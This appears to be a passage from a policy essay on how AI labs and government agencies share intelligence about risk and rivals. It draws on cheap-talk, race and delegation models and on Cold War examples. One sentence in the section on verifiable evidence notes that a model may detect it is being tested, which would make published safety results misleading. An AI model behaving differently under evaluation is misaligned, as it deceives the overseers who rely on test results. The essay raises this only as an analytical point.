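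Even if these practical barriers disappeared and an agency could tell a lab anything, the lab would still have to decide how much to believe. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study a well-informed sender who advises a receiver with somewhat different preferences. The sender loses nothing by talking and the receiver cannot check what it hears, so economists call this cheap talk.

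In the standard example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to that number. The sender would like the action to be higher by b, the sender's bias. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the distance between the chosen action and the one that side prefers.

If the receiver believed every report, the sender would add b to the truth, so the receiver would stop taking reports literally. Precise honesty cannot last, but vague honesty can. The sender can truthfully say which of several ranges contains the number, as long as the ranges are wide enough to make exaggeration unattractive. The largest possible number of ranges is the largest whole number N for which:

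2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b at 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the sender can use three distinct messages. With b at 0.25, it is exactly 1 for two ranges, which is too high, so the sender has only one message and the receiver learns nothing.

For example, let 0 mean that a lab's rival is twelve months behind and 1 mean that the two are level. An agency wants the lab to act as if the rival were slightly closer than it is. The table shows how many messages the agency can credibly send.

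| The agency wants the lab to act as if the rival were closer by | b | Distinct messages |
|---|---|---|
| About a week | 0.02 | 5 |
| About 18 days | 0.05 | 3 |
| Two months | 0.17 | 2 |
| Three months | 0.25 | 1, which conveys nothing |

The three messages in the second case differ greatly in precision because each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4b, or 0.2. The boundaries fall at about 0.13 and 0.47, so the agency can say that the rival is more than 10.4 months behind, between 6.4 and 10.4 months behind, or less than 6.4 months behind. Without advice, the lab's typical error would be about 3.5 months. With this advice it is still about 1.5 months, even though the agency knows the exact answer and wants to shift the lab's view by only 18 days.

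An alarmist agency's reassurances are therefore fairly precise, but it sends its strongest warning in more than half of all possible cases. By contrast, a lab that tends to understate danger conveys a lot when it admits that a model is very dangerous, but little when it says that a model is fairly safe.

It can be hard to tell which way a lab's bias runs. A lab about to release a model gains from making it seem safe, but a lab that wants to impress customers with its model's power, or wants rules that would burden smaller competitors, may gain from making it seem dangerous. The formula assumes that the receiver knows the size and direction of the bias, so real advice may be even less informative than it suggests.

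Agencies can have mixed motives too. The Weapons and Warfare account of the missile gap accuses the Air Force's intelligence chief of exploiting the scare to win a larger budget. The Air Force would have operated many of the new American missiles, and its estimate of Soviet missiles for 1961 was the highest. But the CIA had no missiles to buy, and its estimate was much closer to the Air Force's than to the Army and Navy's. Even the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, estimated at least twice the true number. Bias may explain some of the differences between the estimates, but poor evidence better explains why they were all too high.

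Crawford and Sobel also show that, under certain assumptions, a receiver does better when the sender's preferences are closer to its own. In *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, Lu (2017) extends the model to several senders and finds that the receiver benefits from consulting senders with small and opposite biases. A government might therefore ask for views on an AI model from both the lab that built it and a competitor that would welcome a delay, although a large bias in either could still do harm.

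### Evidence that others can check

The problem changes if the sender can prove what it says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose everyone knows that several labs have reliable test results and can prove them. The lab with the best results will publish them to set itself apart. The next best will then publish too, to avoid being mistaken for a worse lab, and so on. Eventually an official can assume that any lab still silent has bad results.

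In AI, officials often cannot judge a system's safety from what a lab publishes or withholds. A lab that publishes no result may not have run the test, or may be keeping a good result secret to protect a method. A published result is weak evidence of safety if the model may have detected that it was being tested. A lab could also run ten tests and publish only the best result, which would mislead officials who did not know about the other nine.

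Independent testing deals with some of these problems, because the tester chooses the tests and sees all the results. By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test unreleased models, and had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). These agreements are voluntary, but when a lab takes part, the government no longer has to rely only on what the lab tells it.

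The voluntary review that the White House set up in June is harder for outsiders to check. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that it covers models above a classified capability threshold. The head of the NSA decides which models qualify, with the help of classified tests. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluations instead. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), only large companies have read the rules.

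Fortune (2026) reported in August that submitted models would be kept in high-security environments during the review, which could last up to 30 days, with detailed logs of who used them. Good logs would help officials determine what happened in a test. But if the results stay secret, smaller labs and the public will have to trust the government's conclusions, as Americans had to trust Eisenhower's.

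Governments can also publish checkable evidence about rivals, but doing so reveals something about how they gather intelligence. In October 1962 the United States showed the United Nations aerial photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which persuaded people in a way that official assurances could not have. The U-2 spy plane had been public knowledge since the Soviets shot one down in May 1960, so releasing the photographs gave away less than it would have before then. A photograph of a large Chinese data centre could work in a similar way, but publishing evidence from a spy inside a Chinese lab would expose the spy.

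### Exchanging verdicts instead of evidence

Labs and agencies can avoid revealing secrets by telling each other only what they would decide. A lab might say it is ready to advance, and the agency might say it has no objection. This exchange can fail even when both are honest and want the same thing.

Suppose the value of advancing is x + y, and waiting is worth 0. The lab sees x, which depends on the danger and is equally likely to be −6, +2 or +12. The agency sees y, which depends on rivals and is equally likely to be −4 or +4. The lab expects y to average zero, so it says "advance" when x is +2 or +12.

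An agency that has seen −4 can work out that x is either +2 or +12, which averages +7. It therefore expects advancing to be worth +3, and agrees. But if x is +2, the true value is −2, and the lab and the agency have both approved a mistake. The agency would also have agreed if it had seen +4, so the lab learns nothing about y from its agreement, and more discussion of the same kind won't help.

| How the lab and the agency decide | Average result |
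|---|---|
| The agency decides alone | 3.33 |
| The lab decides alone | 4.67 |
| The lab gives its verdict, then the agency decides | 4.67 |
| The agency gives its verdict, then the lab decides | 5 |
| They share x and y | 5 |

The agency's approval adds nothing to the lab's own decision. The result improves if the agency speaks first. It says "wait" if it has seen −4 and "advance" if it has seen +4, so the lab learns exactly what the agency knows. The lab cannot convey its own knowledge as exactly with a yes or no, because there are three possibilities. In real decisions both sides have far richer evidence than this, so a one-word answer will usually leave most of it out, whoever speaks first.

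Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved a more general result in *We Can't Disagree Forever*. Two people who start with the same beliefs, receive different evidence, and take turns announcing how probable they think an event is will eventually agree. But they may settle on a different probability from the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence. This is rare if they announce exact probabilities, because different evidence nearly always leads to different numbers. It is much more likely if they announce only "yes" or "no".

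In the example, the lab could solve the problem by saying that it values its own part at +2. An agency that has seen −4 would then know that advancing is a mistake. For a real decision, a lab could state the present risk and the risk after six more months of safety work, and the agency could state the chance that a rival will get there first. Neither would have to reveal a training method or a source.

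A 2015 directive on analysis for American intelligence agencies defines "very unlikely" as a 5–20% chance and "unlikely" as 20–45%. In the starting example for the cost formula, the lab should wait if the rival's chance of getting there first is below 21%. A report that the rival was "very unlikely" to get there first would therefore support waiting, while "unlikely" would nearly always support going ahead. Labs have no such common standard for terms like Anthropic's "very low" and "low" risk.

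A single figure for the danger of one model doesn't help the agency judge whether a rival's model is likely to have the same fault, which also affects the decision. A number can also seem firmer than the evidence behind it. According to a draft briefing from February 1961 in the CIA history, analysts were fairly confident about the range and design of Soviet missiles but would have preferred not to estimate how many existed, and gave a figure only because the threat was so serious. Whoever gives a number should therefore explain how it was reached and what new evidence would change it. A biased party can skew a number as easily as a verdict, so numbers work best alongside evidence that the other side can check.

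### What groups leave unsaid

Experiments suggest that letting everyone speak freely in a meeting does not solve the problem. Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. They designed candidate A to be the best, with eight good traits against four for each of the others. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose A.

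In other groups, each member received only part of the information. Everyone saw all of A's bad traits but only two of its eight good ones, and each member saw a different two. The members together had enough information to see that A was best, but A looked poor to most of them at the start. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Only about 18% of these groups chose A after discussing the candidates.

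Shared facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. People also tend to defend the choice they arrived with, and facts that others already know can seem more relevant and trustworthy.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind, covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the information everyone had than of the information only one member had, a difference of two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups that mentioned more of the unshared information made better decisions. Whether groups met in person or by computer made no difference.

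These results carry over only partly to officials and engineers. Most of the participants were students who had just met, discussing invented facts with nothing at stake, and they often didn't know that others had different information. An engineer who meets an intelligence officer knows that they have different evidence. That should help, because Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995) found that groups discussed more unshared information when everyone knew who was the expert on what.

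Officials and engineers also have reasons to stay silent that the students did not have. Some of what they know is classified or commercially valuable, and some would take an hour to explain. Public benchmark scores are easiest to discuss because everyone in the meeting has seen them. An odd result from one training run, or an unconfirmed report about a Chinese data centre, is less likely to come up, even though it may matter more.

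A simple remedy is for each side to list the relevant facts it thinks the other lacks before anyone says what they would do. There are already occasions for this. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee held closed-door discussions with agencies, companies and academics for their report on Chinese AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that President Trump's new AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, is also supposed to reach out to AI companies. Someone at these meetings needs the job of drawing out what only one side knows. A lab engineer with the right clearance would be a good choice, because she could understand the technical evidence and be allowed to hear the agency's.

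## How knowing a rival's position changes the risks taken

Suppose an intelligence agency overcomes these barriers and tells a lab exactly how far behind its nearest rival is. The lab can make a better-informed choice about whether to wait, but it may also change how carefully it works. The rival may do the same if it learns the same facts. The cost formula treats the risk from the lab's model as fixed, but competitors partly determine that risk when they decide which precautions to skip. Economists and political scientists have modelled this choice, and they disagree about whether a race becomes safer when competitors know more about each other.

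### Safety as the price of speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in AI & Society in 2016) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

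A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore plays the same role here as L, the loss from coming second, plays in the cost formula.

Take two teams with e at 1, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, and both take full precautions, each has a 50% chance of winning. Suppose one team considers cutting its safety by 0.01. The cut would raise its chance of winning to 50.5%, but it would also create a 1% chance of disaster if the team wins. That risk lowers its chance of winning safely by about half a percentage point, which cancels the gain. Since a larger cut would leave the team worse off, both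 teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is 0.

Suppose each team knows its own capability but not the other's. In equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its plan, each sets its safety at half its capability. If the other team does this, its score is also half its capability, so it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A team with capability c and safety s therefore wins with probability c − s, and its AI then works with probability s. The product s(c − s) is greatest when s is half of c. Weaker teams therefore take more risk. The stronger team always wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

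If both capabilities are public, the leader has to beat one known opponent. The laggard thinks defeat is as bad as disaster, so it will drop every precaution for any chance of winning. To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety level no higher than its lead. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more allows full safety. The lead is that large in a quarter of cases. In the rest, the risk averages about 56%, so the overall risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

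In this example, most of the danger appears when the teams learn their own strength. Learning the rival's strength as well adds only about 8 percentage points. Other assumptions change the pattern, as the model's formulas show:

| Teams | Enmity | Range of capabilities | No capability known | Each knows its own | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 to 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
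| 2 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When capabilities vary widely, skipping precautions seldom changes who wins, so the risk falls whether teams know every team's capability or only their own. It falls much less when all capabilities are known, because two teams then take risks whenever they are close. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner takes risks only when both are weak, which is much rarer. When teams are less hostile to each other, public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge, because the team that is behind has less reason to gamble and a given lead lets the leader keep more of its precautions. With five teams, the risk comes mostly from the number of competitors and hardly depends on who knows what.

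Armstrong and colleagues conclude that "we'd be better off not knowing". In their model, that holds when the alternative is knowing nothing at all. Real labs know a good deal about their own strength, so the last two columns are more relevant to them. In those columns, whether labs are better off not knowing a rival's position depends on enmity.

### How much a small lead is worth

In that model the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up but let luck decide part of a race between two states. If k is a state's score, its capability minus its safety, then state i beats state j with probability:

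exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ))

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does. A score lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance when m is 1, 73% when m is 5, and 98% when m is 20.

In the model, learning a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. Suppose m is 5 and enmity is 0.9. If two states know they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2/(0.9 × 5), or about 0.44, so the chance of disaster is 56%. If they know instead that one is ahead by a full unit of capability, the leader takes every precaution and the chance of disaster is about 10%. All of that risk comes from the laggard, which cuts corners and still wins about one time in six.

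Which effect is stronger depends on m. In the main numerical case from Emery-Xu and colleagues, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. For these values, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* would give a risk of about 49% whether each side knew only its own capability or both sides' capabilities. When luck also affects who wins, private knowledge is riskier when m is below 6, and public knowledge is riskier when m is just above 6. At m = 6, a lead of a tenth of the capability range gives a 70% chance of winning, so public knowledge is safer unless fairly small leads are decisive.

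This happens because states that know they are evenly matched respond strongly to luck. At m = 10 they keep a safety level of only 0.22, but at m = 2 they take full precautions because cutting corners now gains them little. States that don't know each other's positions respond more slowly, and a state that fears it is behind may keep taking risks it doesn't need to take.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high once that is clear. By that reasoning, a lab that can predict its next model's abilities from the size of the training run is in a more decisive race than one that still needs a new idea. Secrecy would then become safer relative to openness as the race nears its end.

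They illustrate the two effects with Cold War cases. During the missile gap, the United States wrongly thought it was far behind and built more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965. They suggest that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this. Sputnik instead intensified competition by showing that the Soviets were slightly ahead in a close race, and Eisenhower then gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project. Both cases are good evidence that beliefs about a rival change how hard a state competes, but weaker evidence about precautions, since a larger missile force or a faster satellite programme isn't the same as a higher chance of an accident.

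The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In AI, a lab that comes second will often still launch its own system. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk of disaster too, each side suffers less of the harm its own carelessness causes, and so takes less care. The states' safety falls by up to 45% when both sides' precautions matter equally, enmity is 0.9, and neither side knows its own capability or its rival's. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues advise readers not to rely heavily on any one model, including their own.

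### How people respond to a rival

Real people may not reason as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each running a company in a technology race. In every round they chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and could then end after any round. Whoever was ahead when it ended won a large prize.

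The more often players chose Unsafe, the greater their risk of losing everything if they won. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a winner's risk was this maximum multiplied by the fraction of their choices that were Unsafe. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% risk than at 60%, but the difference was only 0.03 standard deviations. People's general attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The 10% group differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. A figure caption reports more Unsafe play at the higher risks, while the main regressions point to less.

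The opponent's last move mattered more. In 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had played Unsafe in the previous round. For someone with an otherwise even chance of playing Unsafe, that means a chance of about 65–70%.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result is barely statistically significant, and only in some versions of the analysis. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effects are slightly in the opposite direction. Both findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, and neither establishes cause and effect.

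Participants could always see their opponent's progress, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding it would have made them more careful. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) puts language models into the same game and finds that the models follow more extreme policies than people do, so simulated players would be a poor substitute for people in another experiment.

If the result about copying holds outside laboratory experiments, news of a rival's conduct could spread risk-taking more than news of its position. A developer that hears a competitor has dropped a safeguard may do the same, even if the competitor has not gained ground. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause allows this kind of response, but only under its three conditions.

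### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

In both models of precautions, each side chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to the other's choice. Visibility looks more useful when competitors can respond. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, though Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce one. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from those remarks and ask how quickly each firm would have to learn that the other had paused.

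In their model, two firms keep advancing until each stops for good. While the leading firm advances, a disaster could strike at any time and end both firms' profits. Beyond a certain point, each firm would rather stop if the other does. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past that point, because the firm that stops first knows the other will follow.

Delay makes it costly to stop first. The other firm keeps advancing and taking customers until it finds out, and a disaster can still happen in the meantime. In the worked example, racing forever is an equilibrium if news arrives at a rate below:

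rα / (λ − α + β)

Here r is the rate at which firms discount future profits, and λ is the rate at which disaster occurs while the race continues. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. With r at 0.1, λ at 1, α at 0.5 and β at 0.25, the threshold is 1/15. If time is measured in years, racing forever is an equilibrium only when a firm takes more than 15 years, on average, to notice that its rival has stopped.

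Almost any monitoring would be faster than this threshold, but the example assumes that a disaster takes only a year to arrive on average and that each firm is certain the other is rational. Even delays well below the threshold lead firms to go past the safe stopping point. They go further the longer the delay, roughly in proportion to it when monitoring is fast.

Distrust changes the result much more. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be of a type that never stops, whatever it sees. Using the same figures, suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that the other is rational. The outcome then depends on the average delay in an odd way:

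| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What rational firms can do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 years | Stop together, although racing forever is also an equilibrium |
| Between about 7 months and 2.3 years | Only race until disaster |
| Less than about 7 months | One can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow |

Faster news about a rival at first makes cooperation harder, because it tempts each firm to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If both wait for confirmation, neither stops. When news becomes fast enough, a firm loses so little by stopping first that the risk is worth taking. If the chance that the rival is rational falls below about 5%, monitoring does not help, however fast it is. An agency that tells a lab where its competitor's programme stands may therefore achieve little unless the lab also believes that the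 competitor would respond to a pause by pausing too.

The model treats stopping as permanent, although real pauses are temporary. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, lets firms speed up and slow down. In it, as in practice, companies see a competitor's AI model only when the competitor deploys it. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of the fastest possible pace of development, and cautious firms keep to that slower pace. If rivals see an AI model only after a delay L, a firm that secretly develops at full speed gains a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone notices. If g is one half and the delay is six months, the lead is three months of full-speed development.

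When the danger is low, firms race no matter how quickly they can see each other's work. When the danger is high enough, they can keep to a slower pace however long it takes to see each other's work, because even a firm with a secret lead would have too much to lose by racing. At levels of danger in between, they can keep to the slower pace only if they can see each other's work soon enough.

The longest tolerable delay before firms see each other's internal models depends on the danger. Suppose firms discount profits at 20% a year and g is one half. A year of full-speed work then multiplies a firm's own profits by about 3.3 and cuts its rival's to a third. If development that outpaces safety carries a constant disaster risk of about 10% a year, the longest delay under the model's formula is 6.6 months. At about 18% a year, it is 18 months. Firms that think AI is fairly safe therefore need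 to see each other's internal models sooner to keep to a slower pace.

AISI says government testers first see labs' strongest models after months of internal use, so delays of this length are realistic. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that evaluators working inside the labs, such as METR, could shorten them. That would help only if the evaluators could report outside the lab, telling competitors, or someone competitors trust, that it was keeping to the agreed pace.

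These results seem to contradict the advice that teams are better off not knowing a rival's position, but the effect of knowing depends on what competitors can do with the knowledge. When each side only chooses how many precautions to skip, knowing that the other is close gives both a reason to skip more. If they can react to each other over time, the knowledge also lets each side reward the other's restraint and respond to cheating.

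### When the danger is uncertain too

The two main models, from Armstrong and colleagues and from Emery-Xu and colleagues, assume that everyone knows how precautions affect the risk of disaster. For example, a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, and both teams know it. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this assumption restrictive, and expect that risk-averse states would invest less in safety if they were unsure of its effect. *Racing to Ruin* and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assume that the danger at each level of technology is common knowledge.

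Competitors in these models may lack information about capabilities or about whether a rival has stopped, but they always know the danger. The models therefore don't cover cases where a lab that knows the danger deals with a government that knows the rival, and they can't show which of the two should decide. They also differ on how competitors would respond to learning that the danger was greater than they had thought. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, greater danger makes a slower pace easier to sustain. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether a player waits or deploys, because both players suffer it. A larger catastrophe only widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss.

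The cost formula can at least show how better intelligence about a rival might lead a lab to a worse decision if its knowledge of the technical risk doesn't also improve. Suppose a lab thinks its model carries a 10% risk, but the true figure is 20%. The lab also thinks there is a 15% chance that a rival will get there first during a six-month pause. It waits, which is the right choice at either level of risk. An agency then tells it, correctly, that the rival's chance is 35%. That is above the lab's threshold of 21%, so it goes ahead. If it had known the true risk, its threshold would have been 57% and it would still have waited.

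A lab that overestimated the danger could make the opposite mistake, but competitive pressure and the hope of profit make underestimates more worrying. Before an agency briefs a lab on a close rival, it should therefore want someone outside the lab to have checked the lab's estimate of the danger.

### Could briefings make labs less careful?

The race models compare cases in which both sides have the same kind of knowledge, but a secret briefing informs only one side. The example from *Racing to the Precipice* can be extended to a case in which an agency tells one of the two teams the other's capability. The uninformed team suspects nothing and acts as if each team knew only its own capability.

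The briefed team can predict its rival's score, so it needs only enough speed to beat that score. It takes more care than it would have without the briefing if it learns that it is ahead, and less if it learns that it is behind but can still win. With enmity at 1 and capabilities from 0 to 2, these effects cancel exactly, so the overall risk stays at 33%, while the briefed team's chance of winning rises from 50% to 75%.

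They don't cancel in general. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, the briefing raises the risk from about 1% to 5%, because a strong team that would have taken full precautions discovers that it is narrowly behind. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 1, the briefing lowers the risk from 56% to 52%. If the other team then obtains the same knowledge, perhaps through its own spies, the risk becomes the same as under public knowledge. Such a leak raises the risk to 42% in the earlier case and from 5% to 10% when capabilities range from 0 to 10, but lowers it from 52% to 42% when enmity is 0.5.

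The effect of a briefing also depends on what the lab would have assumed without one. In the starting example for the cost formula, a lab that thinks a rival has a 30% chance of getting there first will go ahead. If a briefing is equally likely to change that estimate to 5% or 55%, the lab will wait half the time, so the briefing makes it more cautious on average. But a lab that starts at 15% would wait without a briefing, and if the briefing is equally likely to change its estimate to 5% or 25%, it will go ahead half the time.

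American labs in 2026 are probably more like the first of these labs than the second. Employees described competitive pressure in *Pacing the Frontier*, which suggests that companies already assume their rivals are close. A briefing that confirmed this would change little, but solid evidence that a foreign programme was a year behind could remove a reason to rush.

An agency that wants labs to believe good news about rivals has to brief them on a regular schedule and report bad news as well. Briefing them only when the news is calming would soon stop working, because labs that understood the practice would take every silence as a warning.

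Even excellent intelligence showing that Chinese labs were far behind would not remove the pressure to take risks in the closest race, which is between Anthropic and OpenAI. The two were level on Epoch AI's general index in October, and each could see the other's score. In the race models, two competitors take the greatest risks when they know they are level and expect a small lead to decide the outcome.

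## Who should hold the decision

Labs and agencies can't exchange everything they know, so whoever decides will lack some evidence. They may also be biased towards moving too fast or too slowly. We can use a simple rule to measure both problems on the same scale.

Suppose the question is how fast to go, and the best pace is x + y. The lab sees x, which depends on the danger, and the agency sees y, which depends on rivals. The two are independent, and the loss from a wrong choice is the square of its distance from the best pace. A lab with a bias of b uses the true x, fills in the average value of y, and then goes faster than that by b. This gives:

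Expected loss = b² + variance of y

The first term is the loss from pursuing the wrong goal. The second is the loss from not knowing about rivals, which for the agency is the variance of x.

If the lab's bias is 0.3 and the variance of y (the rivals' position) is 0.08, the lab's loss is 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17. If the agency's bias is 0.1 and the variance of x (the danger) is 0.20, the agency's loss is 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21. The lab should decide, even though it is three times as biased, because the danger is much harder to guess than the rivals' position. But if the lab can tell the agency enough to halve the variance of the danger, the agency's loss falls to 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11 and the agency should decide.

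| What the parties have passed on | Lab's loss | Agency's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Half the risk uncertainty, to the agency | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Half in each direction | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Half to the agency, everything to the lab | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Everything in both directions | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The agency becomes the better choice once the lab has removed a fifth of the agency's uncertainty about the danger. However well the agency briefs the lab, the lab's loss never falls below 0.09, because information doesn't remove the lab's bias. The least biased party should usually decide when knowledge is easy to share, but when sharing is difficult, it matters more which party already knows about the more uncertain quantity.

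Nobody can measure these biases or variances precisely. The rule also treats going too slowly and going too fast by the same amount as equally bad. If excessive speed could cause a catastrophe, a bias towards speed is worse than its square implies.

### Delegating or asking for advice

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) finds that a decision-maker should delegate a decision to a better-informed party, rather than ask that party for advice, if the conflict of interest between them is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

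In the earlier cheap-talk example, the lab's typical error was about 1.5 months when it relied on advice from an agency with a bias of 18 days. If the lab had let the agency choose, the error would have been 18 days every time. In that example, letting the agency choose works better than relying on its advice whenever that advice would convey any information.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the holder has no private information and knows the size and direction of the other party's bias. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) point out that advice can do better if the bias depends on something only the adviser sees. A lab's bias may well be of that kind, since even its direction can vary.

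The model in *Allocation of Decision-making Authority* (Harris and Raviv, 2005) is closer to the AI case because both sides hold private information. A chief executive and a division manager each know something about the best size for an investment, and the manager always wants to invest more. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) explain in *Accept or Reject?* that the two pieces of information are independent and add together, as x and y do in the rule above. Harris and Raviv find that the executive delegates more often when the manager's information matters more, and less often when her own does.

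Harris and Raviv also find that a more biased manager should sometimes get more authority. A growing bias distorts the manager's choices, but it also makes his reports less informative, and the second effect can be larger. Suppose the lab's bias in the rule rises from 0.3 to 0.35. The loss from letting the lab decide then rises from 0.17 to about 0.20. If the lab's reports to the agency also become worthless, the loss from letting the agency decide rises from 0.11 back to 0.21, and the lab should decide after all. A government that takes the decision away from a lab it distrusts therefore also needs a way to learn about the danger without relying on the lab's word.

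### Formal and real authority

A government could hold the legal right to decide and still leave the choice to the lab in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. The superior picks the project she prefers if she finds out, but otherwise approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because she would probably do worse by choosing for herself.

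Let E be the chance that the superior learns the answer and e the chance that the subordinate does. If her preferred project is worth 1 to her and his is worth α, her expected benefit, before the cost of investigating, is:

Superior keeps authority: E + (1 − E)eα

Subordinate has authority: eα + (1 − e)E

The subordinate investigates harder if nobody can overrule him. Suppose α is 0.7, and he has a 60% chance of finding the answer if his superior can overrule him and a 90% chance if she can't. If she is overloaded and learns the answer herself only 20% of the time, her expected payoff is 0.54 if she keeps authority and 0.65 if she gives it up. If she learns it 60% of the time, her expected payoff is 0.77 if she keeps authority and 0.69 if she gives it up, so she should keep it.

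By this reasoning, a licensing office with few technical staff would mostly approve what labs sent it. Aghion and Tirole find that urgency and overload give subordinates more real authority, and a licensing office in an AI race would probably face both. But their model assumes that an uninformed superior prefers the subordinate's proposal to doing nothing. An official who fears a catastrophe may prefer to do nothing, in which case the lab has to prove its case.

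The claim about effort also applies only to some kinds of oversight. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct and closer scrutiny improves behaviour. Requiring a lab to run certain tests and keep its logs is monitoring of this kind. Choosing among research plans that nobody yet understands is closer to their model, so a regulator who often overrules a lab on such choices could discourage it from studying its options.

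Taking formal authority away from the lab can also make it less willing to share what it knows. In the model, a subordinate whose interests differ greatly from his superior's keeps quiet, because information would help her overrule him. If he has the authority himself, he has no such reason to hide things and gains from a better-informed superior. In the first example, the agency was the better choice if it could learn half of what the lab knew, but the lab might withhold that knowledge once the agency had the power to stop the lab. Evaluators with their own access to the lab's records would make the agency less dependent on the lab's willingness to share.

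### Limits, vetoes and yes-or-no choices

Between full control and a free hand, a government could set a limit on the pace of development and let the lab choose anything below it. Suppose the danger alone determines the best pace, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lab wants to go 0.3 faster. If loss is the average squared distance from the best pace, giving the lab a free hand leads to a loss of 0.09, slightly worse than the 0.083 from ignoring the lab and choosing 0.5. Forbidding any pace above 0.7 reduces the loss to 0.054, because the lab still uses its knowledge when caution is called for but can't exaggerate as much when speed is justified.

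Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested restricted delegation of this kind in a laboratory. A manager had to choose one of three projects, and only a worker knew which was best. The two wanted the same project in three of four situations and had opposite preferences in the fourth. Managers could ask for advice, hand over the choice, or hand it over with some projects ruled out. Those who handed it over imposed tighter limits when a conflict was more likely, as the theory predicts. But managers often kept the decision and asked for advice, and their tendency to do this did not clearly depend on how well interests aligned. Advice also worked better than the simplest predictions implied, because workers were nearly always truthful when they had no reason to lie.

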